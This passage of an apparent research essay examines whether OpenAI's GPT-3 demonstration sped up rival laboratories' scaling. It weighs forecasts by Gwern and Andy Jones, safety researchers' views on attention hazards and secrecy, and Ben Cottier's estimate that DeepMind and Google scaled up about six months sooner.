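He thought Google Brain was too practical and too focused on the short term to fund expensive, speculative research. It had built some very large models, but mostly for likely use in products such as Google Translate. Those models also activate only part of the network for each input, so he did not consider their parameter counts comparable with GPT-3's. He believed DeepMind was trying to reproduce the brain one module at a time. It would spend heavily to scale up a method that had already solved a hard problem, as it had with its game-playing programs, but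 it would not risk the company on a long shot. He dismissed Facebook's laboratory and Tesla as uninterested, and was unsure about the Chinese companies.

He concluded that competitors could afford to copy GPT-3 but lacked "the courage of their convictions", which money could not supply. He forecast that few organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". His test was whether organisations beyond the handful already training large models would start doing so. On 26 October 2020, five months after the paper, he found that no comparable model had come near GPT-3, or even passed the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG.

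Five months was too short for a fair test. By Kevin Scott's account, Microsoft had needed about six months to train the large version of BERT, a model far smaller than GPT-3, even with Google's version as a template. A laboratory that changed its mind in June 2020 would have had to find chips, write software and assemble data before it could start training. The lack of rival models in October could have meant that no other laboratory was interested, or that several were halfway through secret projects.

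Gwern's forecast is in tension with the worry about acceleration, though both start from the premise that rivals lacked conviction. People who feared a race concluded that a convincing result would spur rivals to act. Gwern thought it would not, because those who had dismissed the evidence from GPT-2 and several earlier OpenAI projects would dismiss GPT-3 too.

The premise supports either conclusion, depending on why the rivals were unconvinced. In the invented example, managers who put the chance of success at 10 per cent would start once their estimate passed 16.7 per cent. For a single announcement to raise it that far, they have to think the competitor's result is at least 1.8 times as likely in a world where their own project would work as in one where it would fail. Managers who doubted only because they had never seen good evidence may easily think so. But managers who regard GPT-3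 as a dead end that runs a little further than expected will put the ratio close to one and still not start. An announcement therefore speeds up only rivals who were waiting because of doubts that new evidence could change. Gwern thought the leading laboratories were too stubborn to be persuaded.

### Jones and the overhang

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, expected the opposite. In July 2020 he asked whether the world was in an AI overhang, meaning that people had been able to build much more powerful systems for some time but had not because nobody realised it was possible. He feared it was, and that GPT-3 would within months trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies.

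His case rested on how little GPT-3 had cost. He put the compute at about $5 million and guessed at another $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital projects, very roughly $100 billion in total. A model with a hundred times the compute would cost $500 million at the same prices, and Jones thought that even $1 billion, about 1 per cent of the three companies' annual spending, was entirely plausible. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones considered much further from market.

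He also thought the compute could become far cheaper. The $5 million estimate implied about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, but the raw price of consumer graphics cards suggested a minimum closer to $25, though he doubted that anyone could reach it in practice. He thought the remaining obstacle was that executives still saw language models as charming basic research and had not yet asked how soon the models would make a profit.

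Readers challenged the estimate on technical grounds. One observed that developers usually train a model many times while adjusting its settings, so the cost of a single run understates the total cost. Gwern replied that OpenAI appeared to have trained the full GPT-3 only once. The GPT-3 paper supports him. Brown and colleagues found a bug in how they had filtered their training data, but left it uncorrected because retraining would have cost OpenAI too much, though the sum would have been minor for Google.

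A more serious objection came from the scaling laws. GPT-3 had already used more than a third of the 10,000 petaflop/s-days at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down. If that estimate was right, developers training a model a hundred times larger would run short of data long before money. Gwern answered that GPT-3's architecture was far from the best available and that better ones might go further. Neither side could settle the matter in 2020, and a Google executive could reasonably have taken the objection as a reason to wait.

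Another reader asked whether Google might be right to hold back, if extra scale turned out to be worth less than it cost. He was told that this was at least 30 per cent likely, but that a company would still be mad not to spend a billion dollars on the remaining chance of getting first to a trillion-dollar market. On those figures the bet pays if its chance of success is better than one in a thousand. Hardly anyone at Google can have been 99.9 per cent sure that scaling would fail, so if the market was really that large, the company must have had some other reason for holding back. Its managers may have doubted that the market existed, or that Google would capture it.

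### Was the analysis itself a hazard?

Gwern first published his account of the laboratories as a comment beneath Jones's post. When one reader offered to share it more widely, another objected that OpenAI cared more about the public good than a typical AI laboratory did, and that Gwern had in effect written a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with it. The worry fits Bostrom's narrow sense of an attention hazard. GPT-3 and the budgets were already public, but Gwern had put them together and named the companies that were missing their chance.

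Jones replied that executives would wonder anyway why a competitor had a transformative capability that their own company lacked. He would have been surprised if managers at Google Brain and DeepMind were not already fighting over it. He was more puzzled by why OpenAI had released the API, which warned everyone of what the company intended to deploy. He granted that the thought came easily largely because the API had given people such compelling evidence.

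His reply defends the comment well but does not excuse the demonstration. If the API made the idea obvious to every technology executive, an essay repeating it on a specialist website could add little. But in that case OpenAI itself had drawn its rivals' attention to the opportunity, with a product much harder to ignore than an essay.

The commenter was not convinced that having the thought would lead to action. He pointed out that for fifteen years any car executive could have concluded that the future was electric, yet the traditional manufacturers had been slow to switch. Gwern agreed, saying that nobody had seriously doubted petrol would eventually give way, but the change was always far enough off that companies only ran small research programmes. If that was right, publicising the opportunity was less dangerous than the commenter had feared, because the companies would ignore Gwern's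 essay for the same reasons they were ignoring GPT-3.

The website's moderators faced a similar choice about whether to recommend Jones's post to all their readers. One of them worried that promoting the idea of an overhang might encourage AI companies to act on it. After talking to others, he decided the post added little risk and recommended it.

### The later verdicts

Jones revised his view within a year. Nine months after the post, Google had built a model with many more parameters than GPT-3, but it activated only some of them at a time, and nobody had announced a project with close to a hundred times the compute. Jones called his post "shrill" and wrote that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed that the money was available, but thought he had been wrong to treat his own reaction as typical. He had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, and he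 knew of nobody else who had. He was not unhappy that persuading the people who controlled the budgets had turned out to be much harder than he had supposed.

Gwern at first felt vindicated. In 2021 he observed that others had done some imitating and catching up, but no one had built a model much bigger than GPT-3, let alone made another hundredfold jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He attributed this to the same lack of belief.

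By 2022 he had changed his assessment. He said that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he noted that several organisations had built equivalents of GPT-3 and that Facebook was releasing one publicly. But he still called scaling a minority position among researchers, many of whom were hostile to it.

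He also claimed in 2022 that he had not really expected anything else of the two Google laboratories, given how results "just kept happening" after GPT-3. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, which had called them too set in their ways to change until it was too late. If a steady run of results persuaded the laboratories, GPT-3 was one piece of evidence among many and may not have sped them up by much. Sutskever remembers a more sudden change. He told Patel in 2025 that the scaling laws and GPT-3 came first, "and suddenly everyone realized we should scale". He was compressing several years into a sentence, and as one of GPT-3's creators he may be inclined to give it a large role.

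Gwern has since annotated both essays, and his notes support different conclusions. In the 2020 essay, he asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people would soon be calmly discussing models a hundred times larger, trained on video and other media as well as text. In October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes". He may have meant that GPT-3 set off the race, or only that such models had arrived.

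In the notes to the 2022 essay, Gwern gives the leading role to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. He had predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He now calls this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT's launch created a "Sputnik moment" that panicked those companies into giving the public access. Yet he describes ChatGPT as only a somewhat improved version of a model OpenAI already offered, with a more convenient web page. Researchers at rival laboratories learned little from it about what was technically possible, but their executives learned how many people wanted to use it.

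## How else did safety researchers make the argument before 2023?

Gwern and Jones disagreed over whether GPT-3 would persuade other laboratories to spend more. Even if it did, it doesn't follow that OpenAI should have kept GPT-3 to itself. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. Making advanced AI safe takes time, so the risk is lower if people have longer to work on it before such systems arrive.
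2. When a developer shows a new capability, rivals start sooner or spend more than they otherwise would.
3. Nothing later gives the lost time back, such as a period of slower progress.
4. The developer can choose not to show the capability, and its silence makes a difference.

Together, these four claims show only that a demonstration has a downside, so a developer could accept them all and still go ahead because it thought the benefits were greater. None of the safety researchers discussed below set out all four claims together, and most were writing about something other than publicity.

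### Misuse, leaks and publicity

Researchers worried that sharing AI work could do harm in three ways. People might misuse a released model, for instance to flood the internet with fake articles. Other developers might learn a technique from a paper. And publicity might persuade other organisations to put money and staff into similar work, even if they learned no technique. The argument above concerns only publicity, and a precaution against either of the other two harms can attract more of it.

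OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, keeping the model on its own computers, vetting the applications that outside developers wanted to build, and reserving the power to cut off anyone who broke its rules. The API limited misuse and revealed little about the method, but it made GPT-3 famous. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, found that Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July 2020, nearly two months after the GPT-3 paper came out. On Twitter, mentions rose within about ten days from almost none to roughly 900 every three hours.

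Some of the researchers whose views Shevlane reports thought the GPT-3 paper had done more harm than the model. Connor Leahy, who later co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, told Shevlane that before GPT-3 people had considered scaling silly and unworthy of real researchers. Leahy thought this prejudice had usefully slowed AI down until OpenAI "just torched all of that". He applied Wiener's point about the atomic bomb to GPT-3, saying that 99.9 per cent of the damage was done when OpenAI published the paper.

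Leahy seems to have worried about both a leaked insight and publicity. The insight was the scaling laws, which he called the real problem, but OpenAI had published its main paper on them four months before GPT-3. If GPT-3 then made scaling respectable, it did so through publicity, by getting people to take a published idea seriously. The GPT-3 paper's cool reception makes it doubtful that this happened as fast as his 99.9 per cent implies, though he could still be right if the paper needed to convince only the few people who ran large laboratories.

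Shevlane reports this view without adopting it, but he grants that OpenAI could finely control how people used the model and had no control over what they did with the idea. He says a critic might compare the company to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

Some OpenAI staff also considered publicity before they published papers of this kind, according to an employee whom Shevlane calls Robin. They thought the papers might make deep learning more scientific, which could help safety, but might also make some organisations, including governments, more likely to invest heavily in compute and so speed up a race.

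### Who meant publicity?

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend, announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. Shevlane mentions the decision alongside the criticism of OpenAI and says it was made largely for fear of speeding up AI. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) briefly gave five reasons, only two of which concerned that fear. He also thought outsiders would get little from half-formed ideas, and that his staff would work faster if they spent less time explaining themselves.

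Soares was worried about leaking an insight. If a successful theory of controllable AI resembled interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, he thought MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. It might instead resemble probability theory, which a programmer can mostly ignore when building a system to recognise cats, but which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. He could not tell in advance which it would be. Publicity was hardly a concern, since by his account most people in the field found MIRI's work odd and had no practical use for it.

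He also thought a leak would matter less if artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, or AGI) was already close, because a new theory would have little time to affect how people built it. Publicity could easily matter more in that case, because the organisations it reached would already have most of what they needed to build AGI. People who cite MIRI's policy to support the worry about demonstrations are therefore relying on a rather different argument.

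Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) argued that DeepMind once had a comfortable enough lead to stop and check its work if it came near something dangerous. In his view, OpenAI ended that security by becoming a credible competitor, and by publishing its results it also helped create further competitors who might care less about safety. Hoffman was writing about rivalry and open research, and the harm he described was mostly the loss of DeepMind's lead rather than of time. His argument touches on publicity, because a competitor can unsettle the leader only if the leader has heard that it is capable.

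Hoffman thought it more likely, however, that neither laboratory was working on anything very relevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would do harm by attracting money, talent and attention that might have gone to groups working directly on long-term safety. The worry here is that safety research loses attention, rather than that a rival's managers respond to the attention AI is getting.

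The question came up again after GPT-3. In August 2020 Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally raise the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Friends had been asking him this, usually after talking about GPT-3, and he was surprised to find so little discussion of it. Ben Pace replied that there was an obvious reason to think OpenAI did more harm than good: it seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, by a different route from DeepMind, so it might well be shortening the time until AGI arrived. Pace was describing the direct effect of OpenAI's research rather than the effect of publicizing it. He praised the company's caution over releases and said that his opinion was not very robust. Another respondent came closer to the worry about publicity, saying that OpenAI was speeding up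 AI for everyone and "spreading awareness" of what it could do, but didn't elaborate.

By 2022 researchers had begun to ask the same question about safety work itself. *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of posts on research strategy by Hendrycks and Woodside, had as one of its three pillars avoiding making AI more capable in the name of safety. Their example was anomaly detection, in which a system flags unfamiliar inputs. Image classifiers tend to get better at this as they improve overall, so a researcher can report progress on safety by building a stronger classifier. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to measure both safety and general capability, and to favour methods that improved safety more than the gain in capability usually would.

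Hendrycks and Woodside also considered the objection that any talk of catastrophic risk draws attention to AI and so speeds up investment. They accepted that this might be true but thought the objection "proves too much", because it would also be a reason to give up safety research or confine it to a select few. Their reply applies to warnings, which work only if people hear them. It applies less well to product demos, since a company can do safety research without them.

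The clearest statement of the worry came from Conjecture, Leahy's company. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, made public in 2022, gives five examples of information that staff should presume to be hazardous. Three are leaks of code, techniques or theories that make training faster. The other two concern techniques that are already published. Staff were not to reveal that Conjecture had used such a technique, or even that it was interested in one, because this would draw more attention to the idea.

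This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's strict sense, since the technique is public and the only new information is that somebody competent takes it seriously. A typical capability demonstration reveals a result and hides the method, while Conjecture was trying to hide its opinion of a method that anyone could look up. Either the result or the opinion would show a rival which of many possible projects deserves its time.

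### Would more time help?

The best argument that safety needs time is that some of the work has to happen in order. Soares thought researchers could not clear up some confusions until they had cleared up others. Hendrycks and Woodside described a sequence in which people notice a problem, clarify it, find a way to measure it, propose a solution, and then test and refine it. If they are right, a larger safety budget later could not fully make up for the lost years, because the extra researchers would still have to wait for one another's results.

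Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) argued that a year's delay would be valuable even if nobody could delay AI for long. It would give the world eight billion extra person-years, and people would have to use only a tiny part of them well. Relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did over the pandemic in February 2020. This is plausible, but neither she nor the other researchers estimated how much safer an extra year would make anyone. Without such an estimate, nobody can compare the loss of a few months with the benefits of a demonstration.

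### Would a rival respond?

Grace's article also contains a simple game that helps to show when a rival would respond to news of a competitor. She used it for a different purpose, to question whether AI developers were in an arms race at all. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If either of them builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that costs both players 10. If they escape disaster and only one of them has built, the builder takes 10 from the other. The average result for one player is then:

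| This player's choice | Other player holds back | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. A player who believes nobody is building should hold back, but should start building if they learn that the other has started. A capability demonstration could reveal this.

With the other payoffs unchanged, copying is the best policy only if the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, nobody should build. Below 45 per cent, each player should build regardless of what the other does, so news of a competitor should not affect the decision. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the game suggests that rivals who think AI is fairly safe will not be waiting for a competitor to start. If they are holding back, it must be because they have not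 realised that they could build AI or that doing so would benefit them, and the game leaves out both possibilities.

People sometimes overlook a valuable idea for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness. Grace used this example to show that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. But if a published result can go unused for 11 years, drawing attention to it could save a great deal of time. Penicillin is a favourable example for this argument, though, and in 2020 several rich laboratories were reading each other's papers on language models within days.

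### Would the lost time stay lost?

Few of these writers defended the claim that lost time is never made up later, though Grace collected objections to it. If the money available for AI hardware grows by a certain amount each year, a burst of spending today may leave less room for growth later. Powerful AI would then arrive on the same date, and researchers would have had longer to study systems that resemble it. Safety research may also be more productive when models are more advanced, in which case a leader that can pause only once should wait to do so. Grace knew of no decisive analysis of these points and thought that they could "basically all go either way". One reply to Shimi had gone further and defended early scaling as safer.

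If the objections are right, a demonstration could make the next model arrive a year earlier without making a dangerous model arrive sooner. Most writers who complained about acceleration did not say whether they meant the next model or a dangerous one.

### Can a developer stay silent?

MIRI could keep quiet about its research because it had little to sell. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, collaborate, get feedback and raise money. He called these drawbacks substantial and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. It seemed workable in 2018 partly because money had become less of a constraint. By contrast, OpenAI in 2020 had a billion dollars from Microsoft and, according to a member of staff, some reason to show that it could earn money. Shevlane observes that GPT-3 needed publicity to do well as a product.

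Even an organisation that is willing to keep a secret may fail. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 employees has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all its secrets, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of them leaks. That falls to 21 per cent if each employee's chance is 95 per cent, and to 4 per cent if it is 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that employees leak independently of one another, but it explains why the company restricted its secrets to small named groups.

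Keeping a capability quiet also achieves little if someone else demonstrates it soon afterwards. The closest thing to an estimate of that delay is a guess by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, which Grace quotes in a note. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back from building a catastrophic AI, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world a year later, though he put a question mark after "year". He was talking about a decision not to build the system at all, so a developer that builds it but keeps quiet would presumably gain less time.

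### Arguing about it in public

The case rested mostly on informal posts, and several were openly tentative. Hoffman warned that he might well change his mind after publishing, and Grace said she was undecided about whether any near-term attempt to slow AI down was a good idea. Laboratory staff had more information, but it did not settle the question. Robin told Shevlane that OpenAI's discussions about whether to publish consisted largely of abstract arguments for and against, which were hard to decide between. Staff could look at how people had received similar papers, but every paper differed in some way.

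A former MIRI employee who posts as Vaniver explained in a reply to Shimi why open debate was difficult. People speak in public both to work out what is true and to get others to act, and these aims are hard to separate. Someone who thinks OpenAI is dangerous may choose the words most likely to change its behaviour, even if other words would settle the question faster. The people who know most are close to the company and have reason to be careful. It is much easier to name three researchers who are making the world safer than three who are making it more dangerous, partly because of what might happen to them.

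That last concern was plausible. Much of the discussion under Hoffman's post shifted from OpenAI to an anonymous programmer's claim to have received death threats from people worried about AI. Other readers asked for evidence, which the programmer declined to give.

Vaniver's other two obstacles would remain even if everyone spoke freely. Indirect effects can outweigh direct ones. Suppose that DeepMind would have failed to build a safe AI, but that alarm about DeepMind led to the founding of OpenAI, which succeeds. DeepMind's own work would then have been harmful, but its existence would have been good overall. Vaniver also thought that judging a whole organisation was too coarse, and preferred to judge particular policies, such as giving everyone access to AI. Any such judgement also needs a baseline. In response, Shimi compared the real world with one in which OpenAI did not exist but its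 researchers did. Those researchers might have built a large language model somewhere else, so by this comparison OpenAI is responsible only for what it added.

Grace found in late 2022 that safety researchers had long accepted that they should not speed AI up, but treated trying to slow it down as close to taboo. She suspected that people associated the idea with sabotage, or feared alienating friends who worked at AI companies. The worry about acceleration was therefore accepted as a reason to be careful with one's own work, but few people demanded the same care from others.

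Arguing that publicity speeds up rivals may also alert them. A reader had already raised this problem over Gwern's comments on Google and DeepMind. Conjecture tried to avoid it by publishing its rules for secrecy without revealing the secrets, but one reader complained that, apart from the five examples, the rules didn't help people decide what was hazardous.

Secrecy also hides evidence of whether announcements speed up rivals. The people who made a laboratory's plans are best placed to know whether GPT-3 changed them, but Conjecture told its staff not to reveal even an interest in a published technique for faster training. A laboratory with the same rule would be unlikely to disclose that it had started to scale up its models because it had seen a competitor do so.

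## How much sooner did rivals scale up because they had seen GPT-3?

Ben Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), part of a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates that DeepMind and Google scaled up six months sooner because they had seen GPT-3, with a wide 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months.

How much GPT-3 sped up a rival is different from how long that rival took to catch up. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. If DeepMind would have finished that month anyway, GPT-3 did not speed it up. Meta did not finish training OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, until 20 months after the paper. Yet GPT-3 may have sped up Meta more than DeepMind, because without it Meta would have had nothing to copy. When a reader asked for the acceleration instead of the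 catch-up times, Cottier replied that it was much harder to estimate because it required reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

### Nine models

Cottier studied diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text one token at a time, used all its parameters on every input, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, with enough data to roughly follow the scaling laws. GPT-3 itself took about three times that many operations. He admitted that compute is a flawed measure of ability because a developer can waste it.

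Seven of Cottier's nine cases met the definition: GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Google's PaLM, Meta's OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, and BLOOM, which the company Hugging Face built with many outside researchers. PanGu-α, from Huawei and several Chinese institutions, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the independent research collective EleutherAI, fell short, but he included them because they looked like failed attempts at the same kind of model. A quicker survey, up to September 2022, found 13 GPT-3-like models in all. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of the project, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier also consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

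Many of the dates are his estimates:

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | June 2021 | August 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | July 2021 | October 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 |

The gaps between the last two columns explain some of the confusion at the time. When Gwern looked for rivals to GPT-3 in October 2020 and found none, DeepMind was a month or less from starting to train Gopher. Gopher had existed for months by the time Jones called his own warning shrill, but it used less than twice GPT-3's compute, far short of the hundredfold jump he had feared.

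Meta's entry in the table is generous. Cottier first counted OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because its accuracy was only about 2 per cent lower on 14 tests, but in January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely a significantly worse model overall.

### What the rivals lacked

Compute was the main obstacle for most would-be imitators. Cottier put the cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million, and the total with trial runs and experiments at $49 million, far above the $5 million that Jones had used. Better chips had cut the cost of the final run to about $1.7 million by the time Meta made its copy. Even so, Cottier estimated that compute typically cost 16 times as much as the salaries of the people using it. The next obstacle was expertise, especially in spreading one training run over very many chips. With the possible exception of BLOOM, only teams of ten or more at AI companies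 had managed it.

EleutherAI set out from the beginning to reproduce GPT-3 but could not get enough compute. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company that wanted to test its hardware, lent it chips for free. But CoreWeave's budget was limited and chips were scarce, so EleutherAI ended up with a model that had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Sid Black, who did most of the work, thought there was a 40 to 50 per cent chance that his team had the necessary skill and lacked only the compute. Cottier suspected that this was too optimistic, because the team never faced the problems that would have come up in a full-sized attempt.

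According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the necessary compute, data and engineering skill well within reach, but had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictable the gains from scale were. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with language models, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent model before OpenAI did, but that she could not say whether it would have been a priority.

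Cottier also allowed that DeepMind's researchers may have seen the promise of scale as clearly as OpenAI's did, but that OpenAI was more willing to bet on it. If so, DeepMind's researchers learned little from GPT-3, and any effect it had was on the people who had to approve the bet.

Cottier also ranked the factors that were not strictly necessary for building a GPT-3-like model but made it easier or more likely. He put publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first, then sponsored compute such as CoreWeave's, then free software for training large models. The ranking supports the worry about attention hazards less strongly than it seems to, because he was very uncertain whether the hype had much influence on the decisions of any particular leading developer, and those developers matter most to the argument. He also had no measurement of publicity's effect that he could compare with the price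 of chips.

### From eleven months to six

Cottier began by making three estimates of how much earlier GPT-3 came than people in the field had expected. If they had expected a model of that size in April 2021, for example, then GPT-3 came 11 months early, and rivals who copied it might have gained up to about 11 months.

For one of them, he extended past trends in training compute until they reached GPT-3's level. The answer depended heavily on which models he included:

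| Trend he extended | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning period | 17 | 40% |
| Language models, recent years only | 9 | 20% |
| All models, whole deep-learning period | 33 | 20% |
| Unusually large models of all kinds | 22 | 10% |
| All models, recent years only | 75 | 10% |

The weighted average is about 25 months. But these trends mostly describe an average model, and GPT-3 was one of the most expensive of its time. Language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted for their date, so Cottier also looked at when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That date was late July 2020, which makes GPT-3 only two months early. His third figure, 12 months, came from a researcher who had trained large models at an AI safety laboratory and thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards scaling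 about a year sooner.

He gave the three figures weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The average trend alone gives 25 months and the upper range alone gives two, so Cottier's estimate of 11 months mostly reflects how he chose to weigh them. He considered the 75-month figure noisy and gave it little weight, but leaving it out lowers the average trend to 19 months and the final estimate to nine.

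Cottier's interval of 5 to 17 months is also too narrow. For each of his three estimates, he set the margin of a 90 per cent interval at ten months, the standard deviation of the trend figures without the outlier. If the errors are normally distributed, one standard deviation either side covers only about 68 per cent of cases. Correcting this widens the final interval to roughly 1 to 21 months. He himself noted that the interval should be wider because two of his estimates used the same data and were likely to be wrong in the same direction.

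A larger difficulty is that GPT-3 could have come 11 months early without speeding up anyone, if everyone had ignored it. Cottier started from the 11 months and lowered the estimate to six by judgement. He did so because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising, and because leading developers' growing interest in language models since 2018 suggested that they were closer to acting than the compute trends implied. He widened the interval to between 1 and 18 months because, he wrote, he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans at the time.

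For the models in the table, a six-month speedup would mean that without GPT-3, DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 and Google would have finished PaLM around May 2022. The same figure for both companies is odd, because Cottier says DeepMind was already paying attention to large language models in 2020 and Google much less so. This suggests that seeing GPT-3 could have saved Google more time.

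### What people in the laboratories said

The best testimony comes from Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, because he and his colleagues wanted them for research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. But he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The Gopher paper also credits GPT-3 as an inspiration.

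This fits an attention hazard better than an idea hazard. The people doing the work at DeepMind already believed in it, and GPT-3 seems to have helped them win the organisation's support. Irving didn't say how many months sooner DeepMind scaled up as a result, and it wasn't clear what he meant by "GPT-3". He could have meant what people in the field knew before publication, the paper, the excitement that summer, or all of them. Some of DeepMind's interest may also have come from hiring people like Irving, who had seen OpenAI's approach from the inside, and a quieter launch would not have prevented that.

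The estimate of a year is the only direct one from someone who had trained such models, and that researcher said it was hard to know for sure. According to the researcher, other groups were already training larger models every few months and getting better results, though not everyone could see that scale was the main ingredient. Turc, by contrast, thought GPT-3 was "impressive from an engineering point of view" rather than surprising. All three people may be right about the colleagues they knew, but their impressions are weak evidence for a specific number.

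Cottier acknowledged such weaknesses. He said that this was his first major project on AI governance, that many of his figures could be wrong by a factor of several, and that many of his main conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He also studied only language models. One reader pointed out that much smaller companies had matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 far more quickly. Cottier's explanation was that Stable Diffusion, one of the imitators, needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and ran on chips up to six times as efficient, so training it may have cost about 1/36 as much. When compute is that cheap, many more rivals can act on a result they hear about.

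### Would they have done it anyway?

In August 2020, in the LessWrong discussion that Adam Shimi had started, the commenter Veedrac argued that models were growing without OpenAI's help. The chipmaker NVIDIA had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model as "practically an afterthought", and Microsoft seemed to have trained the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG mainly to test DeepSpeed, its software for building large models. Neither company had to believe that scale would lead to AGI. Bigger models outperformed competitors' models, and a manager could justify spending less than $5 million on one by pointing to a $100 million market as easily as a $100 trillion one. OpenAI's stronger belief in scale let it scale up in a single step, while the others would do so one paper at a time. Veedrac thought the difference was at most "a handful of years".

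Gwern replied that a few years decide who gets there first. Many people's estimates of when AGI would arrive had also shrunk so far that a few years made up much of the time left. His example was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. He said countless organisations could have afforded to build something like it years earlier, but nobody was fanatical enough to do so until the hardware cost only about $1,000.

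He expressed this as a rule that somebody will attempt such a project once resources multiplied by fanaticism pass some threshold. (He wrote the inequality the wrong way round, as another reader noticed.) We can use the rule to translate conviction into time. Suppose the resources available for language models grow as fast as their training compute had been growing, about 6.3-fold a year in Cottier's data. A result that doubles a rival's conviction then brings its project forward by about four and a half months, the time resources take to double. A tenfold rise in conviction brings it forward by 15 months, and Cottier's six months corresponds to a rise of about two and a half times. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure conviction this way and the growth in compute was itself partly a growth in conviction. But they illustrate why even a dramatic change of mind may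 save less than a year or two when resources are growing quickly.

Veedrac conceded that a few years could decide who owned the technology, but doubted that they would make much difference to alignment research. He wrote that it would be better for OpenAI to build AGI in 2024 than for someone else to build it in 2026. He also thought the AlexNet comparison was out of date, because fanaticism is hard to sustain without results, and AI had plenty of results by 2020.

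The two were arguing over OpenAI's whole effect on the field, including its willingness to build GPT-3 at all. If OpenAI had built GPT-3 and told nobody, it would have affected outsiders much less but would still have had its lead. The effect of showing the model can therefore be much smaller than the gap they had in mind.

Veedrac's own examples suggest that the gap was short. NVIDIA published its model in September 2019, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which was about twice as large, in February 2020. If the size of their largest model had kept doubling every five months, the two firms would have matched GPT-3 around the middle of 2021 and reached 530 billion parameters early in 2022. They finished a joint model of that size, Megatron-Turing NLG, around July 2021, roughly half a year ahead of that schedule. This agrees with Cottier's figure, but probably by luck, because a trend drawn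 through two points is weak evidence. Microsoft was also OpenAI's investor and supplied its compute, so it may not have needed a public announcement to learn about GPT-3.

### Shared causes

The developments that led OpenAI to build GPT-3 could also have led rivals to scale up without OpenAI's example, and OpenAI may just have responded fastest. OpenAI had published its scaling laws in January 2020, and any laboratory could have acted on them. Interest in language models had been growing since 2018, when Google released BERT and OpenAI released the first GPT. Hardware was improving quickly, and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, free software for training large models, had been available since 2019. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all later built on it.

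Knowledge of scaling also spread when people left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 project, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. The founders already knew from their work at OpenAI that scaling worked, so they hardly needed a public demonstration. One commenter on Cottier's study guessed that the new company had matched GPT-3 by about mid-2021.

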